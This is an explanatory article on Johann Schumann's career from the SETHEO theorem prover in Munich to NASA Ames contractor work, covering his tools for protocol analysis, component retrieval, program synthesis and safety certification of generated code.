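# Johann Schumann: from automated theorem proving in Munich to NASA Ames

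## Education, employers and posts from 1980 to 2026

Johann Schumann is a German computer scientist who works on the reliability of safety-critical software, mainly for aircraft and spacecraft. At the Technical University of Munich he helped build SETHEO, a program that searches for logical proofs. Since May 1999 he has worked at NASA's Ames Research Center at Moffett Field, California. He has been employed there by four contractors (Caelum Research, RIACS, SGT and KBR) and, as far as the documents show, never by NASA itself. His work at Ames has included automatically generating programs together with proofs of their safety, flight control systems that learn, and monitors that check an aircraft's systems during flight.

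First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations, including statements with "for all" and "there exists". An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for a formal proof without human guidance. Formal methods use logic and mathematics to specify software and prove properties of it. A specification states precisely what a program must do. Verification means checking that software meets its specification, and validation means checking that it serves its intended purpose. Together they are called V and V.

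A routine that averages the readings of n sensors adds them up and divides by n. Its specification might require n to be greater than zero in every call, because division by zero can crash a program. An engineer can write that requirement in first-order logic, and a theorem prover can try to derive it from formulas that describe the program. A proof would settle one point of verification. It would not help engineers decide whether an average is the right thing to show a pilot when one of three sensors has frozen, which is a matter for validation.

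In May 2014 Schumann gave an interview to Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian AI safety group. In *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems*, Muehlhauser records that Schumann assumed any software of reasonable complexity has at least as many bugs in its specification as in its code.

### Munich, 1980 to 1999

The fullest account of Schumann's Munich years is his own *Curriculum vitae*, which is undated but whose last dated entry is from February 2003. He studied computer science at the Technical University of Munich from 1980 to 1986, with a minor in electrical engineering. His diploma thesis was a portable monitor and debugger for microprocessors, with a bootstrap loader and some basic functions for multiprocessing.

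In June 1986 he joined the university's artificial intelligence group, "Intellektik", and stayed until May 1991. For the first three and a half years he worked on the "Logical Connection Machine", a project within ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme for information technology. His doctoral thesis from this period was titled "Efficient Theorem Provers based on an Abstract Machine". An abstract machine is an imaginary computer with an instruction set designed for one kind of task, in this case searching for proofs. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Johann M. Ph. Schumann* lists Eike Jessen as his first adviser and Wolfgang Bibel as his second.

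Schumann had already left the university when it awarded his doctorate on 28 October 1991. He spent July to September of that year in Tokyo as an invited researcher at ICOT, the institute that ran Japan's "Fifth Generation" project to build parallel computers for logical inference. From September 1991 to June 1992 he led software development projects at Leading Edge Technology Transfer in Gräfelfing, just outside Munich.

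He returned to the university in July 1992 and was a member of its Automated Reasoning group until April 1999. Until the end of 1996 he led the PARIS subproject in a research centre funded by the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main public funder of research. He also took part in the project "SETHEO II". From September to December 1995 he was an International Fellow in the Artificial Intelligence Center at SRI International in Menlo Park, California, and from January to August 1997 he was at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley.

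The second of those stays overlapped with work towards his habilitation, a German qualification above the doctorate. It is awarded for a further substantial body of research and certifies that the holder can research and teach a subject independently. German universities traditionally expected it of anyone they appointed to a chair. The DFG supported Schumann with two habilitation grants, one for all of 1997 and one from August 1998 to April 1999. Munich conferred the degree on 9 February 2000, by which time he had been in California for nine months. His thesis was titled "Automated Theorem Proving in Software Engineering", and a book with the same title followed in 2001. The titles of his two theses, nine years apart, show that his interest had shifted from making provers fast to finding out what they could do for people who write software.

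### Four employers at Ames

Schumann joined the Automated Software Engineering group at Ames in May 1999, first through Caelum Research and then through the Research Institute for Advanced Computer Science (RIACS), which belonged to the non-profit Universities Space Research Association (USRA). He gives no date for the move to RIACS, but he had made it by May 2001, when he became the institute's associate director for software engineering. He held that post until February 2003 and stayed with the institute afterwards. The projects he lists from these years include AutoBayes and AutoFilter, two systems that generate programs, and techniques for verifying and validating controllers based on neural networks. He also worked on turning example scenarios into statecharts, which are diagrams of the states a program can be in and the events that move it between them.

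He was still at RIACS on 11 February 2009, the date of his slides on software health management, which means detecting and diagnosing software faults while a system is running (Schumann 2009, *ISWHM*). His next recorded employer is SGT (Stinger Ghaffarian Technologies), a company from Greenbelt, Maryland. *Analysis of Air Traffic Track Data with the AutoBayes Synthesis System*, by Schumann, Cate and Lee, lists his affiliation as "SGT, Inc./ NASA Ames". The paper was written for a 2010 conference, and Springer published it in 2011. He therefore moved after February 2009 and by 2011 at the latest, but no known document dates the move more closely.

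SGT's contract history does not narrow the gap. SpaceNews carried NASA's announcement that the company had won a contract worth up to $300 million to support the Intelligent Systems Division at Ames, in areas including robust software engineering. According to a later SpaceNews notice, the second option year started on 29 September 2011. The two notices differ on whether the base period was three years or two, so the contract would have started in 2007 or 2008. Either way, SGT was supporting the division while Schumann was still at RIACS, and he did not change employer when the contract began.

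In 2014 NASA chose SGT for another contract of up to $300 million. In a biographical note that May, Muehlhauser gave Schumann's title at the company as Chief Scientist Computational Sciences.

SGT then became part of KBR, a large engineering and services company. When NASA awarded the next support contract in January 2020, with a ceiling of $400 million, it described SGT as "a KBRwyle business unit", Washington Technology reported in *NASA taps incumbent KBR for $400M research support contract* (2020). Schumann also moved to KBR. The earliest known evidence is a set of 2020 workshop slides by He and Schumann, *A Framework for Software Health Management Using Bayesian Statistics*, which lists his affiliation as "KBR". Whether he transferred on the day of the purchase or later is not documented. In its 2023 technical journal, KBR called him a KBR Technical Fellow, his most recent known job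 title.

### What contractor status means

NASA civil servants are federal employees, hired and paid by the agency under federal personnel rules. A contractor scientist is employed by a company or institute, which NASA pays for the work. The Ames support contracts have largely been cost-plus-fixed-fee, which means NASA reimburses the company's costs, including salaries, and adds a fee set in advance. If the company loses the contract, its staff at Ames may have to find another employer or another place to work. US rules reserve some decisions, such as awarding contracts, for government officials.

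In daily research, the distinction between contractors and NASA employees is much less visible. Contractor staff work at Ames, often use NASA email addresses, and can lead projects. Schumann was a RIACS employee when he served as principal investigator of a three-year NASA-funded project on software health management, which began in October 2008 and had partners at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Los Angeles. The distinction appears mostly in the affiliations listed on papers. A 2013 article by Srivastava and Schumann lists Srivastava's address as NASA Ames Research Center and Schumann's as "SGT, Inc., NASA Ames". Schumann's titles of "Chief Scientist" and "Technical Fellow" were also ranks given by SGT and KBR, and don't indicate a position in NASA's own hierarchy.

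A name on a NASA group page does not reliably show who employs that person. Schumann's group, now called Robust Software Engineering, includes Corina Pasareanu, who is employed by Carnegie Mellon, according to CMU CyLab. It also includes Ignacio López-Francos of KBR, who, KBR reports, received a NASA Ames Honor Award in the "Contractor Employee" category. The group's page does not distinguish either of them from the civil servants. NASA's page for the diagnostics and prognostics group does add "(KBR)" after some names, including that of Chetan Kulkarni, a frequent recent co-author of Schumann's.

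### Present role

Guillaume Brat, who works in the same group as Schumann, names him as the technical contact for R2U2 in the April 2025 slides *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*. R2U2 is a runtime monitoring tool that checks a system's behaviour against stated properties while the system runs. Brat lists Boeing, NASA's Johnson Space Center and the German aerospace centre DLR among the organisations that R2U2 has reached. Outsiders can get it only under a usage agreement, whereas most of the group's other tools are open source.

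An August 2026 copy of NASA's *Robust Software Engineering* page lists Schumann among the group's members, with his first name spelled "Johan" and no employer or title. It marks the group's work on program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from high-level descriptions, as "not currently active". Program synthesis had been his main work in his first years at Ames. The current projects on the page include runtime monitoring, with R2U2 as one of the tools.

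The newest evidence of Schumann's employer is a paper slightly older than that copy, *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, which lists Kulkarni and Schumann at "KBR Inc, NASA Ames Research Center". The paper combines R2U2 with a probabilistic method of diagnosis. It appeared in the proceedings of the *36th International Conference on Principles of Diagnosis and Resilient Systems* (Quinones-Grueiro, Biswas and Pill, 2025). The conference met in Nashville in September 2025, and the volume came out that November.

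In June 2025, NASA announced that it intended to extend KBR's support contract at Ames by two years without a competition (Edwards, 2025). HigherGov, a database of government contracts, now lists 30 April 2028 as the end of the ordering period. Schumann's work presumably falls under this contract, since it serves his group's division, but no document confirms this.

Researchr's *Johann Schumann* page lists him on the programme committee of the NASA Formal Methods conference in 2023 and 2024, and he chaired its robotics session in 2024.

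### Publications

The dblp bibliography lists Johann Schumann's computer-science papers from 1986 to 2023. A May 2026 copy of his RankDBLP page adds three from 2025, for a total of 90 items. Most have co-authors, who differ by subject. The periods below are approximate, and the subjects overlap slightly.

| Years | Main subjects | Frequent co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1992 | Fast and parallel theorem provers, among them SETHEO | Reinhold Letz, Stefan Bayerl, Wolfgang Bibel, Manfred Jobmann |
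| 1994–1999 | Provers applied to communication protocols, authentication and the search for reusable software | Bernd Fischer, Reinhold Letz, Christoph Goller |
| 2000–2007 | Program synthesis, safety proofs for generated code, neural-network controllers | Bernd Fischer, Jon Whittle, Ewen Denney, Yan Liu |
| 2008–2013 | Software health management, testing of air traffic software | Ashok Srivastava, Ole Mengshoel, Adnan Darwiche, Dimitra Giannakopoulou |
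| 2014–2018 | R2U2, collision avoidance between aircraft | Kristin Rozier, Patrick Moosbrugger, Dimitra Giannakopoulou |
| 2019–2025 | Formal requirements, statistical analysis of adaptive systems, certification of machine learning | Anastasia Mavridou, Thomas Pressburger, Yuning He, Konstantin Dmitriev |

Schumann worked on neural networks earlier than the table suggests. In 1989 he, Wolfgang Ertel and Christian Suttner published a paper on using backpropagation, the standard method for training such networks, to learn which steps a theorem prover should try first. In 2010 he and Yan Liu edited a book on neural networks in high-assurance systems, where the networks themselves need checking.

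The papers on requirements, from 2020 to 2022, concern FRET, a NASA tool for writing specifications. An engineer types a requirement in a restricted form of English, and FRET translates it into a logical formula. Engineers can then check a set of requirements for consistency before anyone writes the program, or pass the formulas to R2U2 as properties to monitor. Schumann was one of several authors, usually the last named. The work relates directly to his earlier complaint to Muehlhauser about bugs in specifications.

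In the most recent period, Schumann has again worked with researchers in Munich, co-writing papers on the certification of machine learning for aircraft with Konstantin Dmitriev and Florian Holzapfel of the Technical University. They and two other Munich researchers worked with him on *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023), a case study of a neural network that reads airport signs.

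Schumann has also written a smaller group of papers with Gabriele Scheler that have little to do with software assurance. The first, from 2003, is about the modulation of signals at synapses, and the latest appeared in the *Journal of Computational Neuroscience* in 2025.

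## SETHEO: a theorem prover and its use on software

SETHEO (short for "SEquential THEOrem prover") takes a list of assumptions and a conjecture, all in first-order logic, and searches for a proof that the conjecture follows. It works by refutation, adding the conjecture's negation to the assumptions and looking for a contradiction. A contradiction means the assumptions and the negated conjecture can't all be true together, so the conjecture must hold whenever the assumptions do.

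### From formulas to instructions

After the negation, everything must be converted to clauses for SETHEO. A literal is a simple statement or its negation, such as "pump 1 is running" or "pump 1 is not running", and a clause is a list of literals joined by "or". "If pump 1 is running, pump 2 is running" becomes "pump 1 is not running or pump 2 is running". Clauses cannot express "there exists", so the conversion introduces a new name instead. "Every sensor has a backup" becomes "b(x) is a backup of x", where b is a new function that gives a backup for each sensor x.

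A preprocessing module then simplifies the clauses. For instance, it can drop a clause that is always true, or one that can't contribute to a contradiction because it contains a literal whose opposite occurs nowhere else.

A compiler named "inwasm" translates the remaining clauses into instructions for an abstract machine, and a second program, "sam", executes them. The machine is a variant of one that David Warren designed in 1983 for Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of logical rules. Prolog systems were already good at unification, the operation a prover performs most often. Unification means finding values for the variables in two expressions that make the expressions identical. For example, "b(x) is a backup of x" unifies with "y is a backup of sensor 5" if x is sensor 5 and y is b(sensor 5).

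Prolog by itself is not a prover for all of first-order logic. In *A Prolog Technology Theorem Prover*, Stickel (1992) lists three changes that made it one in his own system, which is related to SETHEO: a check that stops unification from producing circular expressions, a search with a rising depth limit, and an extra inference rule called reduction. SETHEO also uses the rising limit and the reduction rule.

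### One refutation by hand

Let p stand for "pump 1 is running" and q for "pump 2 is running". The three assumptions are that at least one pump is running (p or q), that pump 2 runs whenever pump 1 does (not-p or q), and that pump 1 runs whenever pump 2 does (p or not-q). The conjecture is that both are running. Its negation gives a fourth clause, (not-p or not-q).

SETHEO builds a tree called a tableau. It starts with one clause, here the negated conjecture, and gives each literal its own branch. Each branch is a case the prover must rule out, and it closes once it contains a literal and its opposite. An *extension step* takes the literal at the end of an open branch, finds a clause containing the opposite literal, and attaches that clause underneath. The branch ending in the opposite literal closes immediately, and any other literals in the clause become the ends of new open branches. A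 *reduction step* closes a branch without adding a clause, when the branch's last literal is the opposite of one higher up on it.

| Step | Rule | Clause attached | Branch afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | (not-p or not-q) | two open branches: not-p and not-q |
| 1 | Extension | (p or q) | not-p, q |
| 2 | Extension | (p or not-q) | not-p, q, p |
| 3 | Reduction | none | closed: p contradicts not-p |
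| 4 | Extension | (p or q) | not-q, p |
| 5 | Extension | (not-p or q) | not-q, p, q |
| 6 | Reduction | none | closed: q contradicts not-q |

The first three steps correspond to a familiar argument. If pump 1 is off, pump 2 must be running, because at least one pump is. But pump 1 runs whenever pump 2 does, so pump 1 is also running, which contradicts the assumption. The other branch is the same argument with the pumps swapped.

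The table shows only the right choices. At step 2 SETHEO could have attached (not-p or not-q) instead, which would leave not-p as the open end. But not-p is already on the branch, so the search would go in a circle. SETHEO rejects such repetitions, but most bad choices are harder to recognise. *Cooperation between Top-Down and Bottom-Up Theorem Provers* (2011) explains that further steps can't always repair a bad choice in this calculus. The prover therefore has to backtrack, which means undoing its latest choice and trying the next alternative. The search is depth-first, meaning SETHEO follows one series of choices as far as it can before it tries another.

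Depth-first search can run forever without finding a proof that exists. For example, the conjecture "1 is good" follows from the rule "a number is good if the next number is good" and the fact "3 is good". But a search that always tries the rule before the fact will go on to 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on forever, although the fact would have finished the proof at 3. SETHEO therefore limits the size of the tableau, for example by limiting the length of its branches. When the search fails under one limit, the program raises the limit and starts again. With at most three literals on a branch, the search can't go past 3, so it backtracks and finds the fact. The pump proof also needs a limit of three, if one counts the literals in the table's last column.

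This procedure is complete, meaning that with enough time and memory it finds a proof of any conjecture that follows. Only finitely many tableaux fit under a given limit, so every round ends. Any proof is finite, so some round has a limit high enough to include it. If the conjecture does not follow, the limit may rise forever and the user may never get an answer.

### The contrast with OTTER

OTTER, from Argonne National Laboratory, was the best-known prover of the time. It used resolution, which combines two clauses into a new one at each step. From (p or q) and (not-p or q) it derives q, and from (p or not-q) and (not-p or not-q) it derives not-q. A third step combines q and not-q into a contradiction, whereas SETHEO needed six steps after the start.

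A resolution prover saves work by storing results. It derives q once and can reuse it as often as needed, whereas SETHEO has to rule out each branch separately. On hard problems, however, a resolution prover can store an enormous number of clauses, many of them irrelevant to the conjecture. SETHEO needs to keep only its current tableau, and it reasons backwards from the negated conjecture, which Technische Universität München's *The Theorem Prover* presents as its main difference from resolution systems. SETHEO could optionally store intermediate results to reduce repeated work, but repetition remains a weakness of its family of provers. *Reset Early, Reset Often, Eliminate Models* (2026) still starts from the observation that failed attempts leave such provers with little to reuse.

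### Speed, authorship and the parallel version

In 1993 the Munich group reported that SETHEO ran at 70,000 inferences per second on a Sun Sparc 1. That workstation executed about 12 million instructions per second, so each inference took roughly 170 instructions. The figure measures the speed of the engine more than the prover's ability to find proofs, because the number of possible tableaux grows so fast with the search limit that a machine ten times faster may search only slightly deeper.

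Reinhold Letz, Schumann, Stefan Bayerl and Wolfgang Bibel published the system together in 1992, and one can only infer who did what from their other work. Schumann's doctoral thesis was about provers based on an abstract machine, and he was the first author of the 1989 user's manual, so the machine and its implementation were probably largely his. He also wrote DELTA by himself, a preprocessor that derives useful facts before the backward search begins. Letz's papers, including a 1994 article on adding an inference rule, are more about the calculus itself. Bibel had worked out the connection method, one of the theoretical bases of SETHEO, in a textbook whose second edition appeared in 1987. There is too little evidence to identify Bayerl's share.

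SETHEO began as a component of a parallel prover, although its name refers to a sequential one. Schumann and Letz presented the parallel prover, PARTHEO, in 1990. It ran on 16 transputers, microprocessors with built-in links for connecting them to each other. Each transputer ran its own sequential prover and exchanged messages with the others. When several clauses could apply, PARTHEO could give them to different processors instead of trying them one after another. Schumann later favoured cruder methods. The simplest is competition, in which every processor works on the whole problem with different search settings and the first to find a proof stops the rest. The processors communicate only at the beginning and the end, so an ordinary office network is good enough.

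On 1 August 1996 SETHEO took part in a competition at Rutgers University during CADE-13, a conference on automated deduction. *The Results of the CADE-13 ATP System Competition* (Sutcliffe and Suttner, 1997) reports that 18 systems attempted 50 theorems in five categories, with 300 seconds for each run. According to the website of TPTP, a library of test problems for provers, SETHEO came third of eight in its category with 31 proofs, behind a version of OTTER with 32 and the winner, E-SETHEO, with 36. E-SETHEO was a variant of SETHEO with special treatment of equations. Christian Suttner, one of the two organisers, was a Munich colleague of the winners, but *The CADE-13 ATP System Competition* (Suttner and Sutcliffe, 1996) names a panel of three researchers without entries who oversaw the event. By then SETHEO was the work of a larger group, and Schumann is sixth of seven authors listed on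 *SETHEO and E-SETHEO* (Moser, Ibens and colleagues, 1997), the article on the two Munich entries.

### Racing cars without headlights

In *Automated Theorem Proving in High-Quality Software Design* (2001), Schumann asked why software engineers hardly ever used theorem provers, even though the provers had become so good at solving hard problems quickly, the skill that competitions reward. He compared them to racing cars, which lack essentials such as headlights: "although very fast and powerful, they cannot be used for everyday traffic".

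Schumann thought first-order provers could fill a gap left by interactive provers and model checkers. A person has to guide an interactive prover, and Schumann cites proofs that took months and required expert knowledge of the tool. Model checkers automatically examine the states a system can reach and produce a counterexample when a property fails. But they can't handle very large numbers of states, and most don't output a proof that someone else could check. A first-order prover is automatic, isn't restricted to finite systems, and produces a proof.

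In his view, the trouble was that developers had built their provers for the usual test problems, which were small and hard, like problems in mathematics, and carefully prepared by hand. In software work, another program usually generates the proof obligations, the formulas that must be proved to establish a claim about a program. These formulas are often long and full of redundant parts. They come with hundreds of axioms, most of them irrelevant, and in some applications most of the conjectures are false.

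Irrelevant axioms hinder a prover like SETHEO because every additional clause that matches an open literal is another alternative to try, at every level of the tableau. Schumann reports an experiment by Gerhard Schellhorn and Wolfgang Reif with theorems about graphs. Given more than 500 axioms, SETHEO proved 18 theorems and OTTER proved 24. Schellhorn and Reif then kept only the theories on which each theorem depended. A theorem about the length of a list, for example, needs axioms for lists and addition but none for multiplication. With fewer than 100 axioms left, SETHEO proved 29 theorems and OTTER proved 31. This is the best evidence in the paper for Schumann's argument, since the gain came entirely from preparing the input.

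His other demands are partly about logic and partly about ordinary product quality:

- The tool should hide the prover, so that engineers work only in the notation of their own problem.
- When a conjecture is false, the prover should say something useful about why, ideally with a counterexample.
- It should deal efficiently with finite domains, where it may be possible to check every case.
- Answers should come quickly, because somebody is waiting for them. This was his main reason for using parallel machines.
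- Developers should document the input language precisely, including reserved words and the maximum length of names.

For harder verification work he recommended putting automated provers inside interactive ones, so that people supply the central ideas and the machine does the tedious parts. His figures are rough. Several researchers had estimated for him that more than 90% of the higher-order constructs in typical applications translate easily into first-order problems, and Reif thought a prover could ideally solve 25–30% of those problems unaided. One such system, ILF, passed each subgoal to OTTER, SETHEO and a third prover for a few seconds before prompting the user to break the problem down further. The idea is still used in the interactive prover Isabelle, where a tool called Sledgehammer can run automatic provers for a few seconds on every theorem a user types in. If they find a proof,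 Sledgehammer can usually rebuild it inside Isabelle.

### Authentication protocols

Schumann had already built tools that tried to meet these demands. One was PIL/SETHEO, which analyses authentication protocols, the exchanges of messages by which two computers establish each other's identity and agree on encryption keys. Schumann's example in *PIL/SETHEO* (1999) is a four-message protocol between computers A and B, which already share a key. A sends B an encrypted random number. B returns a modified version of it with its own random number, N. A sends N back, and B then sends a new key. The conjecture is that by the end B is entitled to believe A vouches for N in the current exchange.

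The user writes this down in BAN logic, a formal language for what the participants may believe. SETHEO can't process statements about belief directly, so the tool treats each statement as an object and introduces a single predicate, "holds". Each rule of BAN logic then becomes a first-order implication saying that if certain statements hold, another one does too. SETHEO searches for a proof, and other software translates its tableau back into BAN logic and typesets it.

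The resulting proof has two main steps. First, B received N encrypted with a key that it believes only A shares, so A must have sent N at some time. Second, B believes N is fresh, meaning that nobody used it in an earlier exchange, so A must have sent it recently.

If the user forgets to state that B believes N is fresh, the proof fails, and SETHEO by itself would run until its time limit. PIL/SETHEO can instead list everything that B may believe given the remaining assumptions, which is 124 formulas in Schumann's example. A filter for beliefs about freshness cuts the list to eight, none of which mentions N, so the user can see what is missing. The user can also suggest extra assumptions, and the tool reports which of them a proof would need.

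Schumann tested PIL/SETHEO on Kerberos, Needham-Schroeder, Yahalom and at least six other published protocols. It found every proof automatically in under 20 seconds. It also found known errors in early versions of protocols, as far as BAN logic can express them. Schumann calls such logics weak at modelling elaborate attacks. For example, a proof in BAN logic doesn't exclude an intruder who takes part in two exchanges at once and passes messages between them. He recommended the tool for the early stages of design and other methods for the later ones. Other researchers had already analysed the protocols, so the test showed that PIL/SETHEO could reproduce their results quickly, but not that protocol designers would find new errors with it.

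### Finding software components

The other tool, NORA/HAMMR, searches a library for a piece of software that does what a programmer wants. Each component has a precondition, which says what must be true before it runs, and a postcondition, which says what will be true afterwards. The programmer's query has the same form. Fischer and Schumann, in *SETHEO Goes Software Engineering* (1997), accept a component if a prover can show two things:

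(query's precondition ⇒ component's precondition) and (component's postcondition ⇒ query's postcondition)

The component must therefore work in every situation the programmer has in mind and deliver at least what the programmer asked for. In one example, the query is for a function that returns a list with the same items as its input. The library contains "rotate", which moves the first item of a list to the end. This doesn't change which items the list contains, so "rotate" matches the query.

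Schumann and Fischer point out in *NORA/HAMMR* that the idea is simple but very hard to put into practice because of the number of proof tasks. Each query produces a task for every component, and nearly all of the statements to be proved are false. NORA/HAMMR therefore starts with tests that need less computation. It discards components that take or return the wrong types of data, then looks for small counterexamples to the matching condition, and gives the prover only what is left.

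Recall is the percentage of all matching components that the tool finds. In the first experiments, on functions for lists, SETHEO had 20 seconds per task and ran in competition with itself under four settings. It proved all 55 provable tasks in which the query and the component had identical specifications, apart from three errors caused by oversized formulas. It solved 21 of 38 tasks in which the specifications matched but were not identical, the case a programmer would usually care about. Fischer and Schumann put total recall at 63.7% but did not show how they combined the two groups.

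In the 2001 paper, Schumann reports later experiments with a time limit of 60 seconds. The best result he reports for a single prover was a recall of more than 71%, achieved by SPASS, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken. Running SPASS, SETHEO and a third prover, Protein, in competition raised recall to 80%, which he considered acceptable for practical purposes. The tasks consist almost entirely of equations, for which plain SETHEO had no special method.

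A missed proof does little harm here, since the programmer only has to write a function that already existed. Component retrieval can therefore tolerate unusually many missed proofs, whereas 80% would be a poor result for proving a flight program safe. The tool also needs somebody to write a formal specification for every component, and Fischer and Schumann assumed that an administrator would tune each one for the provers. They wrote in 1997 that it still needed many improvements before industry could use it. Both tools support Schumann's diagnosis, because most of the work on each went into the parts around the prover. They are weaker evidence for his remedy, since researchers ran all of these tests on familiar material.

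### The book and the end of SETHEO

Schumann (2001) makes the argument most fully in *Automated Theorem Proving in Software Engineering*, which Springer published in June of that year. One chapter describes the characteristics of proof tasks from software, the next sets out what applications require of a prover, and case studies follow. The longest chapter, at 60 pages, covers techniques for adapting provers to such work. Florian Kammüller, who reviewed the book for a software-testing journal, particularly liked its criticism of theorem-proving researchers for ignoring basic principles of software engineering in their own programs.

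SETHEO changed a great deal after Schumann left Munich. By March 2002 the group there had rewritten it in a dialect of the programming language Scheme and given up the abstract machine, and the simpler program was slightly faster on typical examples. Technische Universität München's *E-SETHEO* shows that by July 2000 SETHEO had also become one of several provers in a larger system, which sorted problems by type and ran different provers on them in turn.

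## Generating NASA software together with proofs of its safety

When Schumann listed what software engineers need from a prover, he assumed that another program would write the proof obligations. At Ames he helped build a system that worked this way. It grew out of two program generators, AutoBayes and AutoFilter, which turn short specifications into code.

### AutoBayes

AutoBayes generates data analysis programs. The user supplies a statistical model, which describes how the user assumes the data arose and which quantities are unknown, and a probability to maximise. The specification contains no loops or other instructions for computing the answer. AutoBayes turns this specification into documented C or C++ code that reads the data and finds the values of the unknowns that make the data most probable.

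Suppose an engineer has n readings of a constant temperature and believes that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The specification declares n, which must be greater than zero, and the readings x(0) to x(n−1). It also declares two unknowns, the mean mu and the variance sigma_sq, and defines every reading as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The goal, `max pr(x | {mu, sigma_sq}) for {mu, sigma_sq}`, is to find the mean and variance that make the readings most probable.

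Algebra is enough to solve this problem. The logarithm of the probability density of n independent readings is

−(n/2) log(2πσ²) − (1/(2σ²)) Σ(xᵢ − μ)²

The logarithm has its maximum in the same place as the density itself and is easier to differentiate. Setting the derivative with respect to μ to zero gives Σ(xᵢ − μ) = 0, so μ is the sum of the readings divided by n. The same step for σ² gives σ² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − μ)². The program therefore needs one loop for the mean and another for the variance. Reduced to its essentials, the first is:

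```c
mu = 0;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    mu = mu + x[i];
mu = mu / n;
```

The specification already requires n to be greater than zero, so the last line can't divide by zero.

For harder problems, AutoBayes represents the model as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend directly on which others, and uses it to split the problem into smaller ones. For each part, it then looks for a suitable schema, which is a generic algorithm with conditions attached. AutoBayes must prove that the conditions hold before it fills in the details. Where algebra gives no solution, a schema can supply a numerical method that improves a guess step by step. One specification can lead to several programs, and AutoBayes can also generate artificial data for testing them.

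*AutoBayes Program Synthesis System Users Manual* (Schumann, Jafari and colleagues, 2008) describes several uses of the system at NASA. One was to group similar outcomes from large sets of simulations, often up to 10,000 runs, including simulations of aborts and re-entries for the Orion spacecraft. Another was to find the moment when a climbing aircraft switches from holding a constant airspeed to holding a constant Mach number. In the model, airspeed stays constant until an unknown time t₀ and then falls steadily, with random noise throughout. The generated program finds the most likely t₀.

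In *AutoBayes* (2003), Fischer and Schumann use the ozone hole as an example of the harm poor analysis software can do. They say the routines for a NASA ozone instrument ignored very low readings, which delayed the discovery of the hole by several years. AutoBayes makes it easier to use a realistic model, because the user doesn't have to program the solution. But if the user's model leaves out low readings, the generated program will too.

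### AutoFilter and statecharts

AutoFilter generates programs that estimate the state of a moving system, such as a spacecraft's orientation, from noisy sensor readings. Its specification describes how the state changes over time and how the readings depend on the state. The generated code is a variant of the Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the next state from the current estimate and then corrects the prediction using new readings. The correction gives the readings more weight when they are less uncertain than the prediction. Most of the computation consists of operations on matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers.

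Schumann also worked with Jon Whittle on generating software designs. An engineer draws example scenarios, each a sequence of messages between parts of a system, and states what must be true before and after each message. Their algorithm uses these conditions to detect when two scenarios pass through the same state. It then merges the scenarios into an editable statechart for each part of the system.

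### From code to proof obligations

A mistake in a generator can end up in every program it produces. Ewen Denney, Bernd Fischer and Schumann did not try to prove AutoBayes and AutoFilter correct. They extended both so that every generated program could come with evidence of its own safety. The method has four stages:

1. The generator writes the code together with annotations, which are logical statements about what is true at particular points in the program.
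2. A second program, the verification condition generator, works backwards through the code and derives proof obligations from a safety policy. The policy is a set of rules saying what each kind of instruction must satisfy.
3. A simplifier shortens the obligations, and an automated theorem prover tries to prove what is left.
4. A small checker confirms the proofs, which then serve as certificates.

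Annotations matter most for loops. A loop may run any number of times, so a proof about it usually needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after each one. For a loop that fills an array from the beginning, a suitable invariant is that every element before the current position has a value. Other verification tools of the time often relied on users to supply invariants. The person who writes a schema knows the algorithm in advance and can write the invariant once, and the generator adapts it to each program along with the code.

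The averaging loop shows how a proof obligation arises. Its array has elements numbered from 0 to n−1, and an attempt to read x[n] would fetch whatever happens to lie next in memory. The safety policy for arrays therefore requires every index to be within bounds. Whenever the program reads x[i], the loop guarantees that i is at least 0 and less than n, so the obligation is:

(0 ≤ i and i < n) ⇒ (0 ≤ i and i ≤ n − 1)

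The simplifier splits this into two parts. The first, 0 ≤ i, is already one of the assumptions. The second is i ≤ n − 1. The simplifier writes n − 1 as pred(n), the predecessor of n, and applies a rule that turns "x ≤ pred(y)" into "x < y". This gives i < n, which is also an assumption. The rule works because i and n are whole numbers. If fractions were allowed, i = n − 0.5 would satisfy i < n but not i ≤ n − 1.

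If the loop had continued while i ≤ n, the second part would have been "i ≤ n ⇒ i ≤ n − 1", which is false when i equals n. No proof would then exist, and the program would get no certificate. A proof attempt can also fail on safe code because an annotation is wrong, an axiom is missing, or the prover runs out of time. The team built a browser that links each obligation to the lines of code that produced it, so that an engineer can look for the cause of a failure.

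A certificate covers only the property in the policy. It can show that a Kalman filter never reads outside its arrays, but the filter could still estimate the spacecraft's orientation badly. The team chose such limited properties because they are much easier to prove than full correctness.

### Testing the provers

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Automated Theorem Provers in Software Certification* (2006), Denney, Fischer and Schumann tested whether existing provers were good enough for the third stage. They generated four programs of 431 to 1,157 lines. AutoFilter produced two, one for the attitude control of the Deep Space One probe and one for a simulator of Space Shuttle dockings. AutoBayes produced the other two, which analysed Hubble images of planetary nebulae, the shells of gas around dying stars.

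Checking each program against whichever of the five safety policies applied to it gave 366 obligations. The team prepared seven versions of these, simplified to different degrees, for a total of more than 25,000 tasks for each prover. The provers included OTTER, SPASS, Vampire and E-SETHEO, the successor to Schumann's Munich prover. Each had 60 seconds per task, and only OTTER ran with settings chosen for the experiment. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among seven provers.

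| Policy | Requirement | Solved without simplification | Solved after full simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array bounds | Every index is within its array | 85.5–99.1% | 100% |
| Initialisation | Every variable has a value before the program reads it | 6.7–72.6% | 95.7–100% |
| Sensor use | The filter uses every sensor input | 26.3–68.4% | 60–100% |
| Symmetry | Certain matrices are symmetric | 16.7–50% | 99–100% |
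| Vector norm | The numbers in certain lists add up to one | 31.5–72.2% | 92.8–100% |

The percentages after simplification overstate how well the provers did, because the simplifier splits large obligations into many small ones, most of them easy. A program is certified for a policy only if the prover solves every task. A prover that solves 99.2% of the 1,345 symmetry tasks leaves about 11 unsolved. Denney and colleagues therefore also counted complete certifications, and by that measure most provers did considerably worse.

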